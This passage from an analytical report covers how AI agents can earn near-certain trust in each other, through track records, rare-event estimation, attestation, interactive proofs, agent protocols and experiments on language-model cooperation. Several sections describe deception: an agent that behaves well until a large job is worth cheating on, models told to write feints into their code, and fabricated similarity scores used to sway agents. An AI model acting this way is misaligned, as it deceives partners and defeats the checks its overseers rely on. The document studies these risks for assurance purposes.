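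People may also ignore small gains. Suppose two agents interact for 1,000 nights and each cooperates until betrayed. A earns 2,000 by cooperating throughout, and can gain only 1 more by defecting on the last night. An agent that ignores gains of 0.05 per cent will cooperate to the end even if it has no doubt about its partner. Faster reactions make the gain from defecting first even smaller. In *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012), people could change their choice at any moment during a 60-second game, and in most versions the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90 per cent. When the 60 seconds were divided into eight rounds, they cooperated less than half as much.

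### Doubt about the right thing

A's doubt about B helps cooperation only if it concerns how B will respond to what A does. If A thought B might cooperate whatever A did, A would defect against it every night. A self-interested B would then gain nothing by being mistaken for such a cooperator, so both agents would defect throughout.

Doubt about B's preferences can be just as useless. Kreps and colleagues consider a B that may prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting A. If everyone knows that A has the usual payoffs, A will defect in the last round. Even a B that prefers mutual cooperation will then defect, because it would be cooperating alone, and by the same reasoning as before, both defect in every earlier round. If each agent has this doubt about the other, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but the game also has equilibria without lasting cooperation. Doubt about the number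 of rounds can help too. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of that number makes cooperation possible.

Cooperation can survive even if A knows that B is self-interested, provided that B isn't sure A knows. B then plays tit-for-tat, hoping to deceive A, and A pretends to be deceived because it earns more that way. Kreps and colleagues show that cooperation can also survive if A knows, and B knows that A knows, but A isn't sure that B knows this. Each agent then keeps up the pretence until near the end of the game.

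In the electronic mail game, A holds back because it can't be sure what B has heard. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, A cooperates because it can't be sure that B is purely self-interested or, if it has found that out, that B knows it has. The effect of doubt therefore depends on which fact is uncertain as well as how uncertain it is. In a long enough game, A can cooperate whether it is 99.999 per cent sure that B plays tit-for-tat or 99.999 per cent sure that B doesn't. But if both owners publicly proved that their agents were purely self-interested, and everyone knew when the last round would be, the agents would defect from the first night.

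## What evidence could justify 99.999 per cent?

The simplest evidence that agent A can have about B is a record of past jobs. Suppose B has done n jobs without failing, and each job had the same probability f of failing, independently of the others. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − f)ⁿ. If this is below 5 per cent, statisticians claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is less than f. For a rate of 0.00001, that takes

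n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99999 ≈ 299,600 jobs.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same answer. After n jobs without a failure, the highest failure rate that can't be ruled out is about 3/n. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the exact formula to the question of when an owner can stop approving an agent's actions one by one. After ten approvals without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 25.9 per cent.

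Confidence of this kind differs from a credence about the next job, which requires A to have a starting opinion, or prior. If A starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, its credence after n jobs without a failure that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Its doubt is therefore 1/(n + 2), which falls to 0.00001 after 99,998 such jobs.

| Failure rate | Clean jobs for 95 per cent confidence | Clean jobs until the expected rate is this low |
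|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 98 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 998 |
| 0.00001 | 299,572 | 99,998 |

A different prior can greatly reduce the number of clean jobs A needs to see. Suppose A believes that 99 per cent of agents never fail and the rest fail once in a hundred jobs. After 689 clean jobs, A is 99.999 per cent sure that B never fails. But nearly all of that confidence comes from the assumption that flawless agents exist. If the good agents actually fail once in 10,000 jobs, 689 jobs will usually not reveal it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach the same conclusion about computer programs. In one of their examples, an observer who tests a program for 1,000 hours can expect it to run for a million hours only if the observer already believed that before the test.

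### How much evidence is behind the number?

The beta reputation system, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002, counts good outcomes, r, and bad outcomes, s. It estimates the probability that the next outcome will be good as (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), which extends the formula above to allow for failures. Eight good outcomes and no bad ones give 0.9, and so do 899 good ones and 99 bad ones. Because the system records the counts, an agent can tell that the second estimate is much firmer, as it rests on 998 outcomes instead of eight.

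Because agents change, the system can multiply both counts by a forgetting factor before it adds each new outcome. With a factor of 0.999, the total count never exceeds 1,000, so the estimate never exceeds about 99.9 per cent. To reach 99.999 per cent, the counts have to cover about 100,000 jobs, and B may have had several updates since the earliest of them.

Jøsang's subjective logic makes the amount of evidence part of the opinion itself. An opinion consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1, and a base rate a, which is the credence A would have without any evidence about B in particular. With the usual settings,

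b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2),

and A's credence that B will behave well is b + au. Two partners can then have the same credence and very different opinions behind it:

| | Base rate | Uncertainty | Credence | Credence after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New agent of a trusted type | 0.99999 | 1 | 0.99999 | 0.66666 |
| Agent with 99,998 clean jobs | 0.5 | 0.00002 | 0.99999 | 0.99998 |

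The number 2 in these formulas is a convention that determines how quickly experience outweighs the base rate. If A's base rate comes from thousands of similar agents, lowering its estimate to two-thirds after one failure is an overreaction, and A should use a larger number.

Second-hand records justify less confidence. If A hears about B from a third agent, the standard rule multiplies the third agent's belief in B by A's belief in the third agent, and counts the remainder as uncertainty. Suppose the third agent reports the 99,998 clean jobs and A's belief in that agent is 0.99. With a base rate of 0.5, A's credence in B is then only about 99.5 per cent.

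### What engineers learned from aircraft

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents did. Littlewood and Strigini cite a common requirement that airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They show that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours. Establishing a median life of a billion hours therefore takes a billion hours of running without failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Even with 10,000 copies being tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

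A rate of 0.00001 per job is far less demanding. Butler and Finelli also note an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely in use but can be given them quickly in tests, which describes some AI agents. If each test job takes one second, 299,572 jobs take three and a half days. If each takes an hour, they take 34 years on one machine but under two weeks on a thousand. So for many agents, running enough tests is easier than making sure the tests are good evidence of how the agent will perform in real jobs.

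The test jobs must resemble the real ones, because a program that handles one input correctly may fail on a very similar one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment into a result for another.

The tests must also cover the current version. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except another long run without failures. An agent that its owner updates every month would need to complete about 300,000 new jobs without a failure every month. Somebody also has to mark the results. A marker that wrongly fails one good job in a thousand raises about 300 false alarms over the test, and a person must examine each one.

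Past jobs under supervision are also weaker evidence because a human reviewer may have stopped B's worst actions before they took effect. B's clean record would then partly reflect the reviewer's work. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* notes that the owner wants to know how often B fails without review.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how much a clean test result should change one's confidence. Suppose A wants to know whether B's rate of harmful replies is one in 100,000 or half that. After 520 clean replies, one for each prompt in a well-known test set, the odds of the higher rate barely change. Even 100,000 clean replies don't quite halve them, whereas a single harmful reply among the 520 almost doubles them. Kaur finds that if the rates being compared were one in 100 and half that, 520 clean replies would be stronger evidence than a single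 harmful reply among 520.

### Estimating what almost never happens

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe a way to estimate rare behaviour without waiting for it to occur. A language model's output is partly random, so even a request it nearly always refuses has a small probability of succeeding. They measure this probability for several hundred requests, take the ten highest values, and find that these follow a regular curve as the number of requests grows. Extending the curve predicts the highest probability in a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten.

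Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter the model so that it misbehaves more often, collect its bad outputs, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. An output that the altered model produces a thousand times as often as the original counts as a thousandth of a case. With 500 samples, they estimated probabilities of around one in 10,000. A related method in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates probabilities as low as one in a billion. Plain sampling would need about 100 billion runs to estimate a probability that low to within 10 per cent.

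These results suggest that a probability of 0.00001 can be measured, but Yang and colleagues worked with two small models and mostly with stand-in events, such as the appearance of a particular word, because they needed to know the true probabilities. With 128 samples per estimate, their estimates for the rarest events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Even a tenfold error matters to A, because if the true doubt is 0.0001 instead of 0.00001, A can tolerate only a tenth of the loss. Both importance sampling methods also require access to the model's internals, which B's owner may not grant.

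All three methods estimate how often an already defined behaviour occurs on inputs like those in the test. Jones and colleagues assume that later requests come from the same source as the tested ones. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewordings can change the probability of a bad answer by several orders of magnitude. If A phrases its requests differently from the testers, the testers' estimate may not apply to A's requests.

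Misconduct that nobody has thought of yet is harder still. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes an audit based on the assumption that auditors will notice any new kind of misconduct that appears at least ten times in the sample. An auditor would need about 1.57 million conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least ten cases of misconduct that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

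### A partner that waits

All these statistics assume that B's past jobs are a fair sample of its future ones. An agent that behaves well until a job is worth cheating on breaks this assumption. Suppose A thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that B is reliable, a 9 per cent chance that it is careless and fails once in a hundred jobs, and a 1 per cent chance that it is waiting for a big job. After 1,000 clean small jobs, A can practically rule out carelessness. But the probability A gives to B waiting for a big job rises slightly, to 1.1 per cent, and even a million more clean small jobs would not reduce it, because a waiting agent would also have a perfect record.

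*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that tests before approval cannot limit later misconduct by a party that behaves normally until it is approved. The self-interested agent that copied tit-for-tat in the long prisoner's dilemma behaved much like such a party.

The record is useful evidence again if B can't tell which jobs matter. A could hide the value of a job, or keep checking after it has begun to trust B. A could also divide a large job into parts, each too small to be worth cheating on. None of these works for a single large transaction whose value is obvious to both sides.

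### Copies fail together

Suppose A asks three AI models to inspect B, and each overlooks a bad agent 2 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all three overlook a bad agent is 0.02³, or 0.000008, which seems to justify 99.999 per cent confidence. But if the three are copies of one model, they may all miss the same bad agents, and the probability could be as high as 2 per cent.

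Using different models helps less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini discuss experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs made the system more reliable, but by much less than if the programs had failed independently. The teams made similar mistakes, and some inputs were hard for everyone. Butler and Finelli add that experiments can't establish independence at very low failure rates, because observing joint failures would take as long as testing the whole system.

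*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a care robot with three safety layers that share a language model. The layers are assumed to fail 5, 10 and 8 per cent of the time. If their failures were independent, all three would fail together in 0.04 per cent of cases, but the assumed rate is 0.4 per cent because of the shared model.

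One advantage of copies is that A can pool their results. If a thousand copies of B each complete 300 varied jobs without failing, A can treat those jobs as 300,000 trials of the program. A can use the pooled record to estimate how often the program fails, but the record doesn't make simultaneous failures any less likely.

### Seventeen questions

Interactive proofs let computer scientists gain confidence much faster. A verifier sends random questions to a prover that claims something is true. If the claim is false, the prover can't reliably answer them correctly.

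Suppose B has two maps of computer networks with the computers' names removed. B claims the maps show different networks, but A can't tell whether they show the same network with its computers drawn in a different order.

1. A secretly picks one of the maps at random.
2. A shuffles the order of its computers and sends the result to B.
3. B has to say which map A started from.

If the networks differ, B can always work out the answer, given enough computing power. If they are the same, the shuffled map contains no clue, and B has to guess. A false claim therefore passes one round with probability one half. It takes at least 17 rounds to bring the probability of passing every round below 0.00001, at which point it is 1/131,072, or about 0.0000076.

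So 17 questions can justify the same figure as a track record of nearly 300,000 jobs. Each question is much better evidence than a job because a prover making a false claim fails it half the time, whereas an agent with a failure rate of 0.00001 passes almost every job. The guarantee also holds against a cunning prover, because B can't see A's random choice even if it knows exactly how the test works and has waited years for it.

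The figure is the chance that a false claim passes the test. A's doubt after the test also depends on how likely it thought the claim was beforehand. If A thought the claim was as likely to be false as true, its doubt nearly equals the figure. If A thought it was nine times as likely to be false, its doubt after 17 rounds is about 0.00007, and it needs 20 rounds to get below 0.00001.

Related methods can check large computations. To test whether B has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly, A can multiply a random list of zeros and ones by B's answer, then separately by the two original tables in turn, and compare the results. A wrong answer passes each test with probability at most one half, and the test is much quicker than repeating the multiplication. Cryptographic proofs can show that a particular neural network produced a particular output without revealing the numbers the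 network learned in training, called its weights.

However, A mainly needs to know that B will keep its word, and a proof that B's computation was correct doesn't show this. B could prove that its network, on receiving A's request, correctly produced the sentence "I will switch at midnight", and still not switch. To prove that B keeps its word, somebody would first need to state that as a mathematical property of a program. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even then, a proof is about a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones.

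### Which program is running?

The proofs of cooperation between programs that read each other's code all assumed that the program shown is the program that runs. Outside a mathematical game, attestation has to establish this. It usually involves a special chip and works roughly as follows.

1. The chip contains a secret signing key that its manufacturer vouches for.
2. When the machine loads a program, the chip computes a fingerprint of it, a short number that would almost certainly be different if a single character of the program were.
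3. A sends a fresh random number. The chip signs this number together with the fingerprint, so B's owner can't reuse an old report.
4. A checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the code it has read.

Fingerprints and signatures are extremely hard to forge without the key, but anyone who has a working key can sign a false fingerprint for any program. The weak points are the chip and the software around it. In 2018, researchers used a flaw called Foreshadow to extract attestation keys from Intel processors. In 2025, other academic teams extracted attestation keys from servers to which they had physical access. Manufacturers generally don't intend the chips to resist physical attacks, but B's owner may well have B's machine in its own building.

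How much this matters depends on the game. In the one-off prisoner's dilemma, FairBot needed only an even chance that its opponent's code was genuine, so fairly weak attestation would be enough. If A could lose 50,000 times what it could gain, it needs to be much surer of the chip.

A genuine fingerprint still covers only what the machine loaded. An AI agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its memory and the messages it receives, any of which can change while the program stays the same. B's owner could include the instructions in the fingerprint, but not messages that other agents have yet to send.

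Even if A knows all of B's weights, it can't yet deduce from them what B will do. Nobody wrote the weights as a set of rules, and researchers can explain only parts of what a large network computes. A can run the network on any one input but not on all of them. Yang and colleagues calculate that GPT-2, a small language model, has about 10^47 possible outputs that are ten tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the number of possible inputs grows with length in the same way.

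It may be easier to verify something smaller than B. For example, a short program could hold a payment until both agents have switched. A could read that program, prove that it works and ask for attestation that it is running. A would then need to trust the short program but could be less sure of the large network. This helps only with promises that a simple program can enforce.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

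Suppose A has checked everything and concludes that B can't cheat. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a conclusion gives only the probability of a bad outcome if the argument is sound. If X is the bad outcome and S means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | S) P(S) + P(X | not S) P(not S).

In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if the argument is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

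Now let there be a 0.1 per cent chance that A's verification of B is flawed, and a 10 per cent chance that B acts in bad faith if so. Even if a sound verification left no doubt at all, A's doubt would be

0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

which is ten times what 99.999 per cent permits. Running more rounds of an interactive proof would not help, because the doubt comes from the software that runs the proof and from the assumptions about what it shows.

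A flaw rate of 0.1 per cent may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also suggest, as a reasonable guess, that one in a thousand simple calculations contains a mistake. A program that thousands of firms use and inspect should be less likely to be flawed than a typical paper, though serious faults have survived for years in widely used software.

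Ord and colleagues argue that when the stated probability is already tiny, a flawed argument is more likely to have understated the danger than overstated it, because almost any other value is higher.

The same reasoning applies to a claim based on testing. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) call for a formal treatment of confidence in such claims. Suppose A is 95 per cent confident that B's failure rate is at most 0.00001, and has no idea what the rate is otherwise. In the worst case, B fails every time if its rate is above that bound, so A's doubt about the next job could be as high as 5 per cent. A would be 99.999 per cent sure of success even in the worst case if it were 99.9995 per cent sure that the rate is at most 0.000005. The worst case is usually too pessimistic, since few agents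 fail every time, but A needs evidence to rule it out.

A second verification can greatly reduce A's doubt if it is independent of the first. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the same 10 per cent chance of bad faith, A's doubt falls to one in ten million. But two verifications that rely on the same chip, library or AI model are not independent. If A would otherwise have been 90 per cent sure of B, even a single verification raises its confidence to 99.99 per cent under the flawed-argument calculation. In the assurance game, that justifies risking a loss of up to 9,999 times the gain instead of 9 times.

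### Matching the evidence to the stakes

Recent proposals for agent protocols (shared rules that let agents from different developers deal with each other) don't require the same certainty for every transaction. Two widely used protocols, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, mostly don't address trust. The first connects agents to tools, and the second helps an agent find another to do a task. ERC-8004, a draft standard from August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain (a public ledger that no single firm controls), is specifically about trust. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) describes the standard's three registries, which record agents' identities, signed ratings from their clients, and reports from independent validators.

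According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), the standard is intended to provide stronger evidence as the value at risk increases. Ratings are meant for small jobs. For large ones, an agent can offer attestation, a cryptographic proof, or checks by validators that repeat its work and have put down a deposit (a stake) they can lose.

| Evidence | What it can show | What A must still trust |
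|---|---|---|
| Client ratings | Earlier clients were satisfied | The clients were real, and B hasn't changed or been waiting |
| Repeated work backed by a stake | Validators got the same result | The validators didn't collude, and stood to lose more than they could gain |
| Cryptographic proof | A particular model produced this output | The proof software, and the model's judgement |
| Attestation | The machine loaded a particular program | The chip, its maker and whoever has access to the machine |

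The early evidence is discouraging. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) reports that two studies of ERC-8004 found that many registered agents were only placeholders and few had detailed evidence about them. It recommends that an agent's identity include its name, operator, software version and permissions. Otherwise, an agent could keep a good rating after the model behind it had been replaced.

Unlike the other kinds of evidence, a stake can also reduce A's loss. Suppose B deposits an amount K that A receives if B fails to switch. A's loss from switching alone falls from M to M − K, so A needs odds of only M − K to 1. If A is 99.99 per cent sure of B and could lose 200,000 times the gain, it should switch only if the deposit is at least 190,001 times the gain. The deposit may also make B more reliable, since B loses it by failing to switch.

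This resembles the bank guarantee for the Norwegian ship, with the money paid in beforehand. B's owner has to tie up a large sum, and somebody has to decide reliably whether B failed. If that decision wrongly goes against A one time in a hundred, A's average loss after a failure rises by 1 per cent of the deposit, or about 1,900 here. A deposit is also little use against harm that money can't repair, such as the publication of a firm's secrets.

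## How do artificial agents act on uncertain trust in experiments?

*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, that is more willing to cooperate the more confident it is that its partner has the same goal. The agent multiplies its partner's payoff by its credence that they share a goal, then adds the result to its own payoff. It therefore values both payoffs equally at a credence of 1 and only its own at 0.

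Suppose agent A is a Bayesian Reciprocator and can give up 1 so that B gains 3. If p is A's credence that B is also a reciprocator, A's expected gain from giving is 3p − 1, so A gives when p is above one third. In the database game, where a cooperator gives up 1 and the partner gains 2, A would need a credence above one half.

A considers that B may be a reciprocator, a selfish player that values only its own payoff, or an altruist that always values both payoffs equally. It starts with credences of 50, 25 and 25 per cent. After each move by B, A multiplies each credence by the probability that this kind of partner would have made that move, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. With the 2.5 per cent rate of accidental moves that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used in many of their simulations, one move changes A's credences as follows.

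| What A has seen | B is a reciprocator | B is selfish | B is an altruist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B gives | 0.66 | 0.004 | 0.33 |
| B keeps its money | 0.025 | 0.96 | 0.012 |

If A had kept its own money first, B's refusal would be weaker evidence against B, because a reciprocator would also refuse to help a partner that seemed selfish. To allow for this, A has to work out what B believes about A, which depends on what B thinks A believes, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this endless chain by having A assume that both agents know they have seen the same moves. A then needs to work out only what any observer of those moves would believe.

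The Bayesian Reciprocator, an artificial agent, competed in simulated populations of ten, in which players with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied. The costs, benefits and available actions changed from game to game. Selfish players won when each pair met fewer than three times, but with three or more meetings, the Bayesian Reciprocator was the most common type. With nine meetings, it stayed ahead of selfish players as long as fewer than about 30 per cent of moves were accidental.

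In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Bayesian Reciprocator also faced fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, constant defection and "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats a move that paid well and otherwise switches. It was the most common player under nearly all the conditions tested, and it kept cooperation going at error rates where constant defection beat the other fixed strategies.

Mistakes in observing moves harmed cooperation more than mistakes in making them. When players met only once but everyone watched every game, cooperation survived even if more than 20 per cent of moves were accidental. But selfish players won once observers misread 7.5 per cent of moves. An accident gives every observer the same false impression, whereas a misreading leaves players with different beliefs while each assumes that the others saw what it saw. Coordination fails in the electronic mail game for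 a similar reason.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report that the results do not depend on the exact starting credence. But the agent's task was easy in one respect, because its list of possible partners included every type in the simulation. An unlisted type that behaved like a reciprocator until a large enough payment was available would have fooled it.

### Telling a language model how similar its partner is

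Language models have no built-in formula for trust, so researchers have to test how they respond to a stated figure. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a single prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They instructed each model to maximise its own points and told it that the other agent's decision-making was X per cent similar to its own, and that the other agent knew this too. They varied X from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and collected ten answers from each model at each value.

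| Model | Response to the similarity figure |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0 per cent, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity, falling to zero above that |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defected at every level |
| GPT-4o (a 2024 model) | Mixed its choices at every level, cooperating slightly more as similarity rose |

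When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. So for six of the nine models, a higher similarity figure clearly produced more cooperation.

Whether they switched at the right point depends on what "60 per cent similar" means. If it means that B makes the same choice as A 60 per cent of the time and the opposite choice otherwise, the threshold is the 75 per cent calculated earlier. If it means that B follows A's reasoning with probability 0.6 and otherwise defects regardless, cooperating earns 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 on average and defecting earns 1, so the threshold is 50 per cent. Kundu and colleagues found that models usually reasoned in the second way.

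Their other experiments support this, because they also raised the benefits of cooperation. The two interpretations then give very different thresholds.

| Payoff from mutual cooperation | Threshold if a partner that doesn't follow A defects | Threshold if it does the opposite of A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% |

With the higher payoffs, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated nearly all the time once similarity reached 10 to 30 per cent. This fits the middle column and rules out the last. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10, which doesn't change the threshold, made no real difference. When Kundu and colleagues let Gemini reason more, it switched sharply at 50 per cent, as the calculation requires. These models therefore respond to payoffs much as an evidential decision theorist would. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout, as a causal decision theorist would.

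Telling a model that its partner is 20 per cent different gives it the same information as saying 80 per cent similar, but the models responded differently to the two wordings. When told the difference instead of the similarity, Claude always defected and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero.

Adding a third player also made most models more cautious than the payoffs justify. Each player could contribute 1 to a pool, which was multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally. A player who contributes loses a net 0.5 but gains 0.5 for each partner that follows, so the threshold for cooperating is still 50 per cent similarity to each partner. Kundu and colleagues suggest that cooperation looked riskier because, at that level, there is only a 25 per cent chance that both partners will follow, though one is enough to break even. Above the threshold, only Gemini cooperated at high rates. DeepSeek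 and Gemma never exceeded 42 per cent, and Claude never contributed.

### Between 90 and 100 per cent

Kundu and colleagues tested no similarity levels between 90 and 100 per cent, so their results can't show whether a model treats 99.999 per cent as certainty. Some models did treat 100 per cent differently from lower levels. Gemma cooperated at "0 per cent different" but not at "10 per cent different", and in the three-player game it cooperated only at 100 per cent similarity.

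In their theory, 99.999 per cent confidence leads to almost the same behaviour as certainty in most games. The theory assumes that a player considering a change of strategy expects its partner to make the same change with probability b. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each prefers to go straight while the other gives way. Both always give way at b = 1, and with the payoffs in the experiment, each goes straight about once in two million times at b = 0.99999. But Kundu and colleagues construct an exception, a three-action game that has stable outcomes at b = 0 and b = 1 but none in between.

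A partner that is 100 per cent similar is in effect a copy, and Claude and GPT-5.4 mini both defected against it. Claude reasoned in writing that a partner that thinks identically will also notice that defecting gives a better result whatever the other does, so both will defect.

Kundu and colleagues describe two studies in which researchers told models outright that their partner was the same model. Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) found that cooperation depended on whether a model expected its partner to reach the same conclusion, not on whether the two were the same model. Long and Teplica (2025) found that models changed their contributions in a repeated public goods game when told they were playing against their own model, identified by name. An owner who deploys two copies therefore can't assume that telling them so will make them cooperate.

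### Trust in a meaningless score

In another experiment, Kundu and colleagues told models where the similarity score supposedly came from. In some versions, the stated source was a test of moral judgement, personality or academic knowledge. In others, it was random coin tosses or die rolls that an outside process had generated and assigned to each agent. Agreement between two random sequences is no evidence about how a partner will play, so a sensible agent should act as it would without a score.

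Gemini and Claude cooperated in response to the random scores as well. DeepSeek and Gemma recognised them as noise, but when the random score was 100 per cent, one still cooperated about a quarter of the time and the other about two-thirds of the time. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Kundu and colleagues point out that people make similar mistakes, such as being more helpful to a stranger who shares their birthday.

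Models also overestimated how similar they were to each other. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, different models often gave different answers. When pairs of models saw a score based on their actual agreement, they nearly always defected and earned 1.02 on average. When each model instead judged their similarity from the other's answers and explanations, the average rose to 1.62.

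The overestimate helped on average because many of the partners had made it too. It would hurt an agent paired with GPT-5.4 mini, which defected whatever the score. An agent that cooperated because the two seemed similar would earn 0, while GPT-5.4 mini would earn 3.

All these scores came from the experimenters' instructions, so the results don't show how far an agent believes what another agent tells it about itself. Kundu and colleagues warn, however, that someone could manipulate deployed agents with fabricated scores.

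### Mechanisms that need less trust

An owner can also change the rules of the interaction so that agents need less confidence to cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of doing this across six language models and more than 50,000 decisions. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game about sharing the returns on an investment, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other.

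In the repeated version, the same players had a 0.8 probability of playing another round together after each round. In the reputation versions, players changed partners but could see records of past play. The other two methods were a mediator, which could play for anyone who delegated to it, and contracts, which set payments between players for particular actions. Each model proposed a mediator or contract, and the group voted on the proposals.

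The scores below run from 0, when everyone defects, to 1, when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the score after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, including the records of a partner's former partners | 0.227 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.321 | not calculated |
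| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediator | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contract | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation, so they were surprised by how much the results differed between mechanisms. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a blog post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tewolde suggests that some mechanisms are easier for a model to understand. A contract states the new payoffs outright, whereas a model has to interpret a record of past play.

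The two most successful mechanisms, contracts and mediation, also remove most of the need to trust the partner. Suppose a contract makes any defector in the prisoner's dilemma pay the other player 1.5. If B cooperates, A earns 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If B defects, A earns 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better however likely B is to defect, so A needs no minimum level of confidence in B. A mediator has nearly the same effect if it cooperates for both players when both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. A then never does worse by delegating, whatever B does. In both cases, A still has to trust whoever enforces the arrangement.

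The results for repetition are harder to interpret. In the prisoner's dilemma, raising the probability of another round from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the cooperation threshold from 43 to 11 per cent, but it had little effect on how much the models cooperated. They may already have been more than 43 per cent confident, which would make their response reasonable, or they may not have done the calculation.

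Under the reputation mechanism, the agents' behaviour contradicted the theory. They cooperated more when further rounds were less likely. They also cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record, whereas the Bayesian Reciprocator would trust the cooperative partner more. Tewolde cautions that the study tested particular versions of each mechanism, and that reputation might work better if the agents first agreed on what counts as good behaviour.

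### Reading and writing programs

Cooperation between programs that read each other's code depends on how well they understand it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave 12 language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated.

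The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers had removed comments and replaced the strategies' names. When they also replaced nearly all the other meaningful names with random strings, its accuracy fell only to 84 per cent. Models were significantly less accurate on programs that made random choices. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But if A reads B's code correctly 88 per cent of the time, its odds of being right are only about 7 to 1, so in the assurance game it could risk a loss of about seven times the gain.

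Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play on its behalf. In each run it wrote ten programs, one after another. Each program could read the opponent's current code, and Kimi K2 could study the opponent's previous code before writing every program after the first. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where that helped.

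Agents told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to write feints into their code. Yet they didn't earn substantially more than their opponents in either the repeated prisoner's dilemma or a game about collecting coins on a grid. This may be partly because the agents told to avoid deception wrote many defences into their programs. Feints could still mislead an agent that bases its trust on a quick reading of a partner's code.

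### From small games to real dealings

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about the prisoner's dilemma, and they seem to recognise the game. In Kundu and colleagues' experiments the actions had the neutral labels A0 and A1, but Kimi K2.6 still referred to the game by name in its reasoning. When the researchers replaced the payoffs with a ranking of outcomes, models usually filled in the textbook payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma and suspect that its simplicity, or its frequent appearance in training data, may be the reason.

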